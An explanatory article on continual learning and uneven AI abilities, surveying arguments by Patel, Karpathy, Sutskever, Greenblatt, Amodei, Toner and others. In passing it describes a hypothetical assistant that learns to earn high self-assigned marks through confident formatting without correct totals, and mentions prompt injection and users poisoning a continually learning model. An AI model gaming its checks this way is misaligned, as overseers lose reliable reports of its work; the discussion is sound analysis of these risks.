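# Continual learning and the uneven abilities of AI systems

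## What does it mean that AI systems are uneven and do not learn on the job?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do AI agents, which carry out longer jobs on a computer with little supervision. The abilities of these systems are uneven, meaning that a system may solve problems almost nobody can solve and then fail at something a child can do. The models also normally stop learning when the developer releases them, so a thousand hours of office work leave the model itself unchanged. Some commentators attribute much of the unevenness to this lack of learning, while others think it has different causes.

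### Jaggedness

The unevenness is usually called jaggedness, a term that comes from the experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated as a working paper in September 2023. The researchers gave realistic work tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with access to OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

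On 18 product development and launch tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that graders also rated their results about 32% higher. In a brand strategy case that required reconciling a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and its users tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

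The researchers chose the brand case because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The study also measured consultants working with GPT-4, not GPT-4 alone, and part of the drop came from consultants trusting it when they shouldn't have. The "frontier" in the title is the line between tasks where AI help improves a person's work and tasks where it makes the work worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called it jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides, even within one piece of work.

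Later writers applied "jagged" to the tool alone rather than to a person using it, and then broadened its meaning. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) has a table of recent usage that includes cases where a bigger model does worse on some tasks than a smaller one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) focuses on neighbouring prompts, where a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. For the argument about learning, it is enough to call a system jagged if it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find equally hard or easier.

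Jaggedness in this sense means that tasks rank differently in difficulty for the machine than for people. A system that was mediocre at everything would not be jagged if it did worse on the tasks that people find harder.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a recent example of this unevenness. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, but the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, got only 50.1% right. People get 90.1%, according to the United Nations University. The two results may not come from the same model, but *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar contrast within a single system. It reports that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted, though this is one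 reviewer's judgement and not a test score. The boundary between what AI systems do well and badly also changes over time. The consulting study gives basic maths as an example of a task that should be easy for a machine but that some language models found hard.

An average score hides this unevenness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems take tests in algebra, essay writing and clock reading. The first scores 70 on all three, and the second scores 98, 97 and 15. Both average 70, but they would suit different jobs. A capability profile is the list of separate scores, read together instead of averaged. Reducing a profile to a single measure of jaggedness is a separate problem.

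### How a model is made, and why it then stays the same

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of simple calculations using numbers called weights, which training adjusts. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) illustrates this with the sliding puzzle that has 15 numbered tiles and one gap. He writes each solved puzzle as a "sentence" in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols record the starting board, each later one names the tile that moves next, and a full stop marks the solution. A network that learns to continue these sentences is in effect learning to predict the next move without being told the rules.

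Pretraining is the same exercise on an enormous body of human text. The symbols (tokens) are now words and pieces of words. Write θ for all the weights together. For every position in the text the model gives each possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(next token | tokens so far)

If the model had given the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. A standard procedure, backpropagation, then works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. This list of sensitivities is the gradient, ∇L, and training moves every weight a small step η the other way:

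θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

After a huge number of such steps, the model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further in the same way on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This recipe is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 flagship, credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

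The training steps stop when the developer releases the model. After that, the computers that run it read its parameters, θ, but never change them. Mathematically, the developer could take another step after every conversation.

Developers have practical reasons for not letting AI systems learn on the job. Of all the places where a system could store something new, the weights take the most resources to change, because each change needs backpropagation and suitable training data (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Learning in Transition*). New training can also damage old abilities, sometimes badly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe how developers safety-test the version they are about to release and assume the results hold for every user afterwards, which makes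 sense only if the system does not change. And one set of weights typically serves all customers, so unless the developer kept separate copies, anything the system learned from one customer would carry over to all the others.

### Three places to keep experience

Language models do learn in temporary ways, and some of the systems built around them keep records, so "does not learn" is too strong. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consulting study, writes in *The Shape of AI*, on his newsletter One Useful Thing, that a major source of jaggedness is that language models do not remember new tasks and learn from them "in a permanent way". Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the possibilities into three levels, according to where the adaptation happens.

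Suppose an AI assistant drafts a shop's sales summary every Monday. The manager reads the first draft and objects that returned goods must be subtracted before the totals are calculated.

At the first level, the correction exists only in the context, the text that the model receives as input. With each new message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, so the second draft takes the manager's remark into account although no weight has changed. This is in-context learning, and anyone who has corrected a chatbot halfway through a conversation has used it. When the session ends, the context is lost, so next Monday's draft has the old mistake in it. Even within one session, the context window has a maximum length, and Hou and colleagues note that very long contexts dilute the model's attention to any one part.

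The second level adds an external memory. The harness, which is the software around the model that manages its tools and records, saves a line such as "subtract returns before totalling" and puts it back into the context the following Monday. The memory features of chatbots work like this, and so do "skills", which are written procedures that an agent can load when a task needs them. Anything nobody wrote down is still lost when the session ends. For example, the manager may also have explained that damaged goods count differently, but the note left that out. Hou and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a system condenses its records and then silently undoes a hard-won improvement because the summary omitted the reason for it. A note also doesn't help if the harness fails to retrieve it.

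At the third level, the system trains on the manager's correction, which changes its weights. Next Monday's draft is then correct without a note, even if the transcript of the session has been deleted. For most users this example is still hypothetical, because Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the first two levels as already in wide use and changes to the weights after release as a matter of research.

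Hou and colleagues find trade-offs among the three places. From the weights to the memory to the context, writing takes fewer resources and the record becomes easier for a person to read, but recall becomes less stable and there is less room for storage. For example, a manager can open the notes file and fix a wrong line, but nobody can correct a few billion weights that way.

### The learner as a pair

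A compact notation covers all of these cases. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe a learner as a pair (θ, s), where θ stands for the weights as before and s for the state that the system keeps outside them, such as memories and saved skills. Experience e, which may include records of past work and any feedback on it, changes the pair according to an update rule U:

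(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The index n counts updates. If the weights θ stay fixed, the rule gives (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so whatever the system learns has to be stored in s. To include the first level, it helps to divide s into the context c of the current session and a store m that remains after the session ends. The cases then differ as follows.

| Mechanism | Weights θ | Context c | Store m | What the next session inherits |
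|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | fixed | grows, then resets | none, or unchanged | nothing |
| External memory | fixed | grows, then resets | changes | whatever the system wrote down |
| Weight updates during use | change | grows, then resets | may change too | the new weights |
| Reading from a fixed document store | fixed | grows, then resets | unchanged | nothing new |
| New model release | replaced by the developer | resets | kept or discarded | a different model |

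Pacchiardi and colleagues use "frozen" only for a system that does not adapt at all and treats every query as if it were the first. More commonly, the word describes the model alone, which is frozen if its weights do not change while it is in use. A system containing such a model can still learn quite a lot through its notes. Most of the argument about learning on the job concerns whether that kind of learning is good enough.

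A change in s or θ also doesn't necessarily count as learning. Continual learning, as Zhao and colleagues define it, aims to improve performance over time from accumulated experience while keeping existing useful abilities. If the assistant misheard the manager and saved "add returns before totalling", the change to its state would persist, but its work would get worse.

The fourth row of the table is easy to confuse with memory. Many companies connect a model to their files, and the harness looks up relevant passages and places them in the context before the model answers. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model facts that were not in its training data. But if the files don't change, the system is in the same condition at the hundredth question as at the first. Pacchiardi and colleagues do list retrieval among their examples of the second level, because a system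 may also write to the store. Once it saves what happened today and looks that up tomorrow, m has changed, and this counts as external memory.

In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights on the task it is trying to solve. If it discards the adjusted weights afterwards, the next session begins from the old weights, θ. Hou and colleagues count extra computation on a query as continual learning only when it leaves something behind that affects later behaviour.

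A new release permanently changes a model's weights, but Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count it as continual learning. They also exclude one-off fine-tuning that a user orders, because neither is continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. This boundary is open to argument, since Hou and colleagues treat a developer's successive rounds of training as a continual-learning problem too, with each round liable to erode what the model learned in the last. But in that case the developer selects the experience, and a user's corrections are included only if the developer happens to collect them. If next year's model reads clocks perfectly because its developer trained it on a million pictures of clocks, that isn't evidence about whether this year's model could have learned the skill from a patient user.

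## Why do Patel and others say that learning on the job is what is missing?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is a real example of the patient user. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending probably more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the podcast. The work made him expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than he had before. People define AGI in many ways, and half a year later he used the term for a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks the main thing holding the models back is that they don't improve with practice.

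### Patel's case in June 2025

Patel had the models rewrite automatically generated transcripts so that they read well, pick out passages to post as clips, and draft essays with him one passage at a time. These short jobs have language as both input and output, so they ought to suit a language model, but he scores the models 5 out of 10 on them. That is one user's rating of the models of spring 2025, without a formal test.

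A new human editor might also start at 5. But Patel's editors became extremely good because they noticed small things, thought about what the audience and their boss liked, and changed how they worked. He found no way to give a model general feedback that lasted. He could reword the system prompt, the instructions that the software puts before every conversation, but the model improved nowhere near as much as an employee does.

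Patel concludes that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. "Context" here means everything an employee comes to know about a firm, its customers and its habits, which is more than the text in a model's context window. A model may therefore do a task better than the average person on the first day but be less useful than that person after six months.

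Patel's best-known illustration is a saxophone lesson. A child learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads these instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that student fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the next one. Patel thinks no instructions would ever be good enough. He thinks users of language models are in the teacher's position, because each new session is like a new student and users can pass on only text.

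The saxophone comparison is convincing for skills that people can't put into words. It fits office work less well, because much of what an editor learns can be put in a sentence, such as "cut the small talk at the start". And unlike the next student in the queue, who has never touched a saxophone, a language model has already trained on a huge number of edited texts. So the argument depends on how much of a job can't be written down, and Patel gives examples of this but doesn't measure it.

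Patel accepts that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first suggestions are bad. After about four paragraphs, he rewrites a passage and shows it the result, and its suggestions for the next paragraph can be good. By the end of the session, that grasp of his style is gone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compresses a long session into a summary to preserve such lessons. Patel often ran into the failure that Hou and colleagues describe, where the agent undid a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the work exists as text.

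A company could train the model further on its own work, but reinforcement learning needs practice tasks and a way to score them. A human editor learns the job without anyone building these for each part of it. Patel imagines a model that turns a general remark into checkable exercises and trains on them, but he thinks this sounds really hard and doubts that it would work across different kinds of tasks and feedback.

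Patel's forecasts follow from this view. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped, because data on them is easy enough to collect. Patel disagrees. He thinks that if progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Models would do many subtasks fairly well, but firms couldn't use them as employees. Claude 4 Opus, then new, could already rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it.

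Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human, for any white-collar work. His test is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a person would. He sees no obvious way to fit such learning into current models, but he points out that seven years is a long time in AI, and that seven years earlier OpenAI had only just released the first GPT. He also gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. So he expects AI to manage some long, messy jobs several years before it learns on the job as people do. Neither forecast comes from a calculation, and he describes his uncertainty as very wide.

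### Why train in the skills one by one?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes AI companies buying large numbers of reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task, such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, and receives a score. He asks why anyone would do this if AGI were close. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use before they start work. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, training them in each skill beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't near.

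His second example is robotics. A person with very little practice can operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work with them, so he thinks the hardware is largely good enough and that robots lack the ability to learn as people do. Because robots learn so much less from each attempt than people do, companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach them to pick up dishes. This is a difference in sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from each example or piece of feedback.

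Training a skill once and giving it to every customer could still be more efficient than having each copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to one company or one week. At a dinner, a biologist told him and an AI researcher that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses what makes her valuable. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, her next small task will be different, and nobody would build a training pipeline for each one. She learns from being told or from looking at her own results.

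Another defence of the spending is that it will lead to an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so the companies must expect models to go on learning poorly. This last point is weaker, because a company can sell slide-making now, whatever it believes about the next few years.

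Patel doesn't expect a single breakthrough. He compares continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which developers have been improving ever since. He expected some company to release a feature called continual learning in 2026, and thought it would be real progress but that human-level learning would take another 5 to 10 years. That range, about 2030 to 2035, includes his earlier date of 2032. Others were more hopeful. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

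Patel also expects that by 2030 companies will have made significant progress on continual learning but will not have automated all knowledge work, and that he will then have to name other missing abilities. He therefore treats learning on the job as the largest gap he can see now, but allows that there are others.

Patel still held to his main claim in August 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated the saxophone comparison, now with an endless line of students. He said that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if all they can do is write text files for the next session. At some point, he argues, the experience has to get into the brain.

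### What Karpathy and Sutskever said

In interviews with Patel that autumn, two well-known researchers agreed with him about this gap, and each named other problems too. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that nobody would yet hire an AI agent as an intern, because the models weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media too poorly, couldn't operate a computer well, and had no continual learning. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said. He guessed that fixing all of this would take about a decade, an estimate he said he based on intuition from some 15 years in the field.

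Karpathy compares what a model has in its weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and what it has in its context to working memory. Patel offered a rough calculation of the difference. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights in one version and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that leaves very little room for each token:

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

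While the model is in use, each token in the context adds about 320 kilobytes of stored intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. The ratio is only suggestive, because it compares amounts of storage and not of useful knowledge. But it fits the common experience that a model answers questions about a book chapter much better when the user pastes the chapter in.

Karpathy said that people seem to move things from one kind of memory to the other while they sleep. Models have no equivalent stage in which they review the day's events, turn them into practice material and train on it, perhaps updating a small set of weights kept for each person. He said this is hard because a model's own output is much less varied than it looks (ChatGPT, he says, has about three jokes), and a model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse.

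Lack of experience alone doesn't explain one of Karpathy's complaints. While he was writing nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot from scratch, coding models kept trying to replace his own routine for coordinating several processors with the standard one, even though they had his code in their input. He blames this on too much memory of how code on the internet usually looks, and it isn't clear that saving more experience would have prevented it.

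Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that he found it confusing how models could do so well on hard tests and then fail at simple things. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

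Sutskever suggested two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or developers may choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want a new model to do well on. If skills also carry over poorly from one task to another, the result is a system that does better on tests than at work. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first.

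Later in the interview he told Patel that the emphasis on continual learning was "important and correct". He said that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning instead. He imagines a superintelligent system as something like a very bright and eager 15-year-old, whom people would send out to become a programmer or a doctor and who would start with a period of trial and error. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that bigger models would keep getting better but that something important would still be missing.

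Sutskever thinks the most basic fault is that models generalise much worse than people. This differs from Patel's claim, because a model that generalised like the 100-hour student would have fewer gaps at release, even if its weights never changed again.

### From "cannot learn" to "stays uneven"

Patel's essays are about how useful AI systems are and when they will become more so, and he doesn't try to explain jaggedness in either of them. Mollick counts missing memory as a major source of jaggedness. He adds on One Useful Thing that without memory AI will struggle with many tasks people can do, even while it is superhuman at others, and that one weak ability can stop a system from taking over a whole job. He also names other weak spots, such as reading medical images and agreeing with users too readily, so missing memory is not necessarily the main cause.

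One participant in an online discussion linked continual learning to uneven abilities, arguing that pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep ability in narrow skills. Developers can now apply reinforcement learning to a wide variety of skills, but they do so by hand and choose the skills before release. Because models have deep ability only in the skills developers chose, their abilities are uneven.

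With this link in place, the whole argument goes as follows.

1. Developers decide before release which skills a model will practise intensively. Patel says this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, and Sutskever says it too.
2. Skill from this practice carries over poorly to other tasks. Sutskever supplies this claim. Patel mostly infers it from how the companies spend their money.
3. A newly released model is therefore strong where it has practised and weaker elsewhere, in a pattern that doesn't match what people find hard. Sutskever and the online discussion supply this step.
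4. Real jobs need many skills that no developer could have chosen in advance. This is Patel's point about the macrophages.
5. People acquire those skills at work, from practice and general feedback. Patel states this in June, and Sutskever agrees.
6. A model with fixed weights can't do the same in a lasting way, and written notes are a poor substitute. Patel states both halves. Karpathy agrees that the models lack a way to move experience into their weights.
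7. So a model's weak places stay weak until its developer releases a new one, while a person in the same job improves. Mollick comes closest to saying this.

Someone could accept all seven steps and still doubt that learning on the job would even out a system's abilities, because the learning would have to raise its weak skills to the level of its strong ones. Patel's forecast assumes this, since it is about a system that learns as well as a person. The participant in the online discussion doubted that the first versions would manage it. They might adapt to a workplace only at the shallow level of pretraining, which could be worth a lot of money but would leave them with deep skills only in the areas their developers had trained. To even out those skills, a system would have to run reinforcement learning on itself for whatever skill it lacked, which is the self-made practice that Patel thought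 sounded really hard.

Poor generalisation would also limit how much a system learns from each lesson. After training on its manager's correction, the shop assistant from the earlier example might subtract returned goods correctly but still count cancelled orders as sales. A person would probably see that cancelled orders should be subtracted too. If the model doesn't, the manager has to find and correct every such case separately, and the system's abilities even out very slowly.

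The argument also explains some gaps better than others. It works well for the biologist's slides, which differ from one laboratory to the next. Reading an analog clock, however, is the same skill everywhere, and a developer could have included it in training. The lack of learning after release may explain why a model that can't read clocks doesn't improve, but the weakness itself must come from earlier, either from the choice of training material or from how the model takes in images.

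## What do critics think holds AI systems back instead?

Most of Patel's critics agree that language models learn poorly on the job, but they disagree with him about how much this matters. Some think other weaknesses stop the systems first, and others think written context can substitute for learning. A few look for a more basic cause of the poor learning.

### Failures in the first few hours

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay. He shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for dramatic change and agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but he thought something else limits AI systems on most useful tasks. For example, models of the time, programming without supervision, couldn't match a person who had three hours for the work. He attributed this to the models being poor agents or simply confused. An employee doesn't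 learn much in three hours either, so a lack of practice on the job probably doesn't explain failures on tasks of that length.

However, the person in that comparison may be productive in those three hours because they have worked on the same code for years. Patel's claim is also about the sixth month of a job, and a failure in the first afternoon doesn't show what would go wrong later. As agents get better at tasks that take an afternoon, their lack of experience should matter more, so Greenblatt's point was strongest for the models of mid-2025.

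Greenblatt also rejects Patel's view that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. He guesses that people at work mostly notice, from a colleague or from the result, that something went well or badly, and then adjust. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, but he thinks current models get less out of it because they learn too little from each piece of feedback and are bad at checking their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing the check. Suppose the shop assistant from the earlier example marked its own sales summaries and trained on the marks. Early on, a high mark might mean that the totals were right. After thousands of rounds, the assistant might have learned to earn high marks with neat tables and confident wording, without getting the totals right any more often.

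He regards both weaknesses as matters of degree and says that models are improving at them. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thinks ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably be enough. He suspects the reason nobody has packaged this as an easy feature is that there are easier gains elsewhere. Someone could easily test his guess by fine-tuning a model on Patel's old transcripts and his editors' versions of them, then checking whether it beat Patel's rating of 5 out of 10. Even then, a person would have had to collect the examples and start the training, and Patel's complaint is that his editors never needed that.

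### Fine-tuning every week

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, commented on the same Dwarkesh Podcast essay that his only serious disagreement with Patel is about the date. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI will learn on the job like a person by the end of 2028, while Patel's date is 2032.

He describes a gradual route in *AI 2027*, where the developer fine-tunes its model every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. He calls the first version janky and expects better methods to replace it within months. His early date rests on a separate argument. He thinks AI will program better than the best people by about early 2028, which would speed up AI research so much that an advance people now expect in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

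Patel himself points out that with frequent fine-tuning, copies of a model could pool what they learn, which no human workforce can do. One AI would in effect be learning every job at once. But pooled training suits skills that many customers share, and Patel's test case is an editor who knows one channel's audience. That seems to call for separate weights for each customer. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from 2026, explains that this is expensive because providers save money by processing many users' requests together, which depends on all the requests going through the same weights.

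The early date is harder to assess, because it depends on the kind of automated research that Patel finds implausible. The best evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast is that models have become very good at programming without learning on the job. But writing code to carry out a research idea is a different skill from having the idea, and his forecast requires AI to become good at both.

### Enough context instead of learning

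Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagrees with Patel more sharply. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (August 2025), he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on, and that today's systems already count as AGI. He thinks they don't need to learn the way people do, as long as they have enough context. Transformer quotes his prediction that further scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He calls continual learning a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that clever people neglect more useful work. He expects someone to solve it eventually, but thinks that work will produce a new type of AI.

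*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* illustrates this position with an analogy to aeroplanes, which engineers built with engines and fixed wings without working out how to fly by flapping.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic elaborated on the argument in an early 2026 conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that people who use coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel answered that programming is a special case because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that if reading the code gives a model what a new employee needs six months to learn, then the context window has replaced learning on the job in at least one profession.

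Both have a point, and Patel's matters more for other kinds of work. The exchange shows that context can replace experience when the experience exists as text, but not how many jobs are like that. Patel also cited a study from the previous year in which experienced developers worked on code they knew well. They felt faster with AI tools but, by his account, got about 20% less done. That fits the idea that someone with years of context gains less from a newcomer's help, even if the newcomer is quick. But the study used older tools, and Amodei said Anthropic's gains were unmistakable. He put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months before.

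The size of the context window is also a practical problem. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens is days or weeks of reading for a person. If it is one week, six months of reading is about 26 million tokens, while Transformer put the longest windows in January 2026 at around 1 to 2 million. Patel once calculated that Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, 26 million tokens would take about 8 terabytes of fast memory for one user, though newer models may need less. Patel added that window lengths had hardly grown in about two years and that users notice models getting worse when the window is very full. Amodei called these engineering problems. He said models do worse on long inputs when their developers trained them on shorter ones, and the remaining difficulty is storing and moving the data.

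A deeper doubt is whether a model can learn something really new from its context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, and that only a change to the weights could create new ones. This is plausible, but the essay has no experiment that tests it. But a commenter under Steven Byrnes's post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* finds learning through long contexts very plausible, because a model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, which lets it do far more than one pass of calculation allows. The commenter grants that imitating people won't teach a model to learn this way if the people leave no written trace of how they learned.

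Some investors are betting against the context view. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* presents Engram, a start-up whose founders want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, giving the model an understanding of the company like that of an employee who has worked there for several years. So far this is only a plan, announced on an investor's website.

### What the laboratories predicted and what they released

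Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher who predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, also expected robotics to start working much faster, according to Transformer. Amodei was already hopeful about continual learning in summer 2025, and in early 2026 he told Patel there was a good chance of solving it "in the next year or two", which could mean early 2028. He also guessed, on what he called a hunch with roughly even odds, that an AI video editor as good as a person with six months' experience was one to three years away, which is still several years earlier than Patel's date of 2032.

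AI companies have so far released tools that work around the gap, such as chatbot memory and the instruction files that coding agents reload every session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, which describes these tools, reports that no leading model could learn by updating its weights after release. Google had published research designs that can, Titans and Nested Learning, but according to Transformer, the Nested Learning model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the Nested Learning work, doubted that it was enough. In August 2026 Patel was still describing systems that pass on what they learn by writing text files, so Douglas's prediction had not come true by then.

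Whether the prediction comes true may depend on how continual learning is defined. Amodei named longer context as one way to achieve it, so Anthropic could reasonably announce success after releasing a model with a much larger context window. Patel wouldn't accept that unless the model also improved the way his editors do. But Amodei mainly claimed that AI companies can get most of the way without continual learning. He thinks broad training and in-context learning may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he is more confident that they are enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

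### Four other sources of unevenness

These replies are mostly about how useful AI will be and when. Helen Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, addresses unevenness directly. In her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she gives four reasons why AI might stay uneven even as it improves.

The first is that some results are easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning works well when there is a reliable score, and she credits this for the rapid progress in mathematics and programming. Business strategy has no such score, and neither does planning a child's summer from a mix of camps, friends and reviews. Learning after release would only partly solve this. A parent could tell the system in September that a camp was a bad choice, which a developer could never have known. But a method that needs thousands of scored attempts can't do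 much with one comment that arrives months late. A system that learns after release might therefore improve fastest at jobs that are already easy to score.

Toner's next reason is that some working knowledge is hard to put into a context window. A colleague of hers manages the centre's finances through several awkward university websites. Some of the guidance is out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. Toner doubts that a model built for this job could be reused elsewhere. Patel makes the same argument. Of the sources of unevenness, learning on the job would affect this one most directly, but an AI would still need access to those websites and people willing to answer its calls.

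Hostile settings are another obstacle. A research group can use AI among people who all want it to work, but a customer service agent or a military system has to deal with people trying to make it fail. One common method is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read. A system that learned from each attack might become harder to fool, but it would also learn from the attackers. Transformer notes that if a model updated on all user feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

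Physical work is the last of the four obstacles. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his own experiments, and she once saw a takeaway container taped to the equipment. She finds it hard to imagine an AI giving him the advice he once got from a German scientist with decades of laboratory experience, even though the scientist could have given it by video call. Learning after release can't give a system hands, but once a robot has them, how quickly it learns from each attempt becomes very important. Patel thinks today's robots lack that speed.

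Toner presents these four sources as ideas and invites others. She thinks AI is probably improving in many of these areas, and accepts that it may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks. Her four sources don't explain one of her own examples. The vision models of 2024 that scored about 50% on PhD-level science questions struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. The answer is easy to check, the picture contains all the information, nobody is interfering, and the task needs no hands. A lack of job experience doesn't explain this failure either. Like the clock-reading problem, the failure probably has to do with how a model takes in images.

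### How little a model learns from each example

Several critics think the main problem is that models need too much data and apply too little of what they learn to new problems. Sutskever made a similar point about generalisation. One participant in an online debate about AGI supposed, for the sake of argument, that AI systems could learn continually, but about 2,500 times more slowly than people. The figure was only illustrative, but the argument is sound. An assistant that needed 2,500 corrections for every one a new employee needs would be learning on the job, but too slowly for an employer to keep using it.

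Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, written by an AI researcher, makes a more technical version of the point. People learn cumulatively, so a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they can't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that training would suggest. The essay argues that this is a bigger weakness than forgetting, which is less of a problem in large pretrained models. It adds that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, since models seem to have produced new mathematical insights without it.

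Patel sets out the optimists' answer in a later essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Models may be a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but a developer pays for training once and then spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Suppose a person needs 100 attempts to learn a skill and a model needs 100 million. If 10 million customers use that skill, the model needs only 10 attempts per customer. This averaging doesn't help Patel's biologist, because she is the only customer for her skill and there will never be 100 million of her slides.

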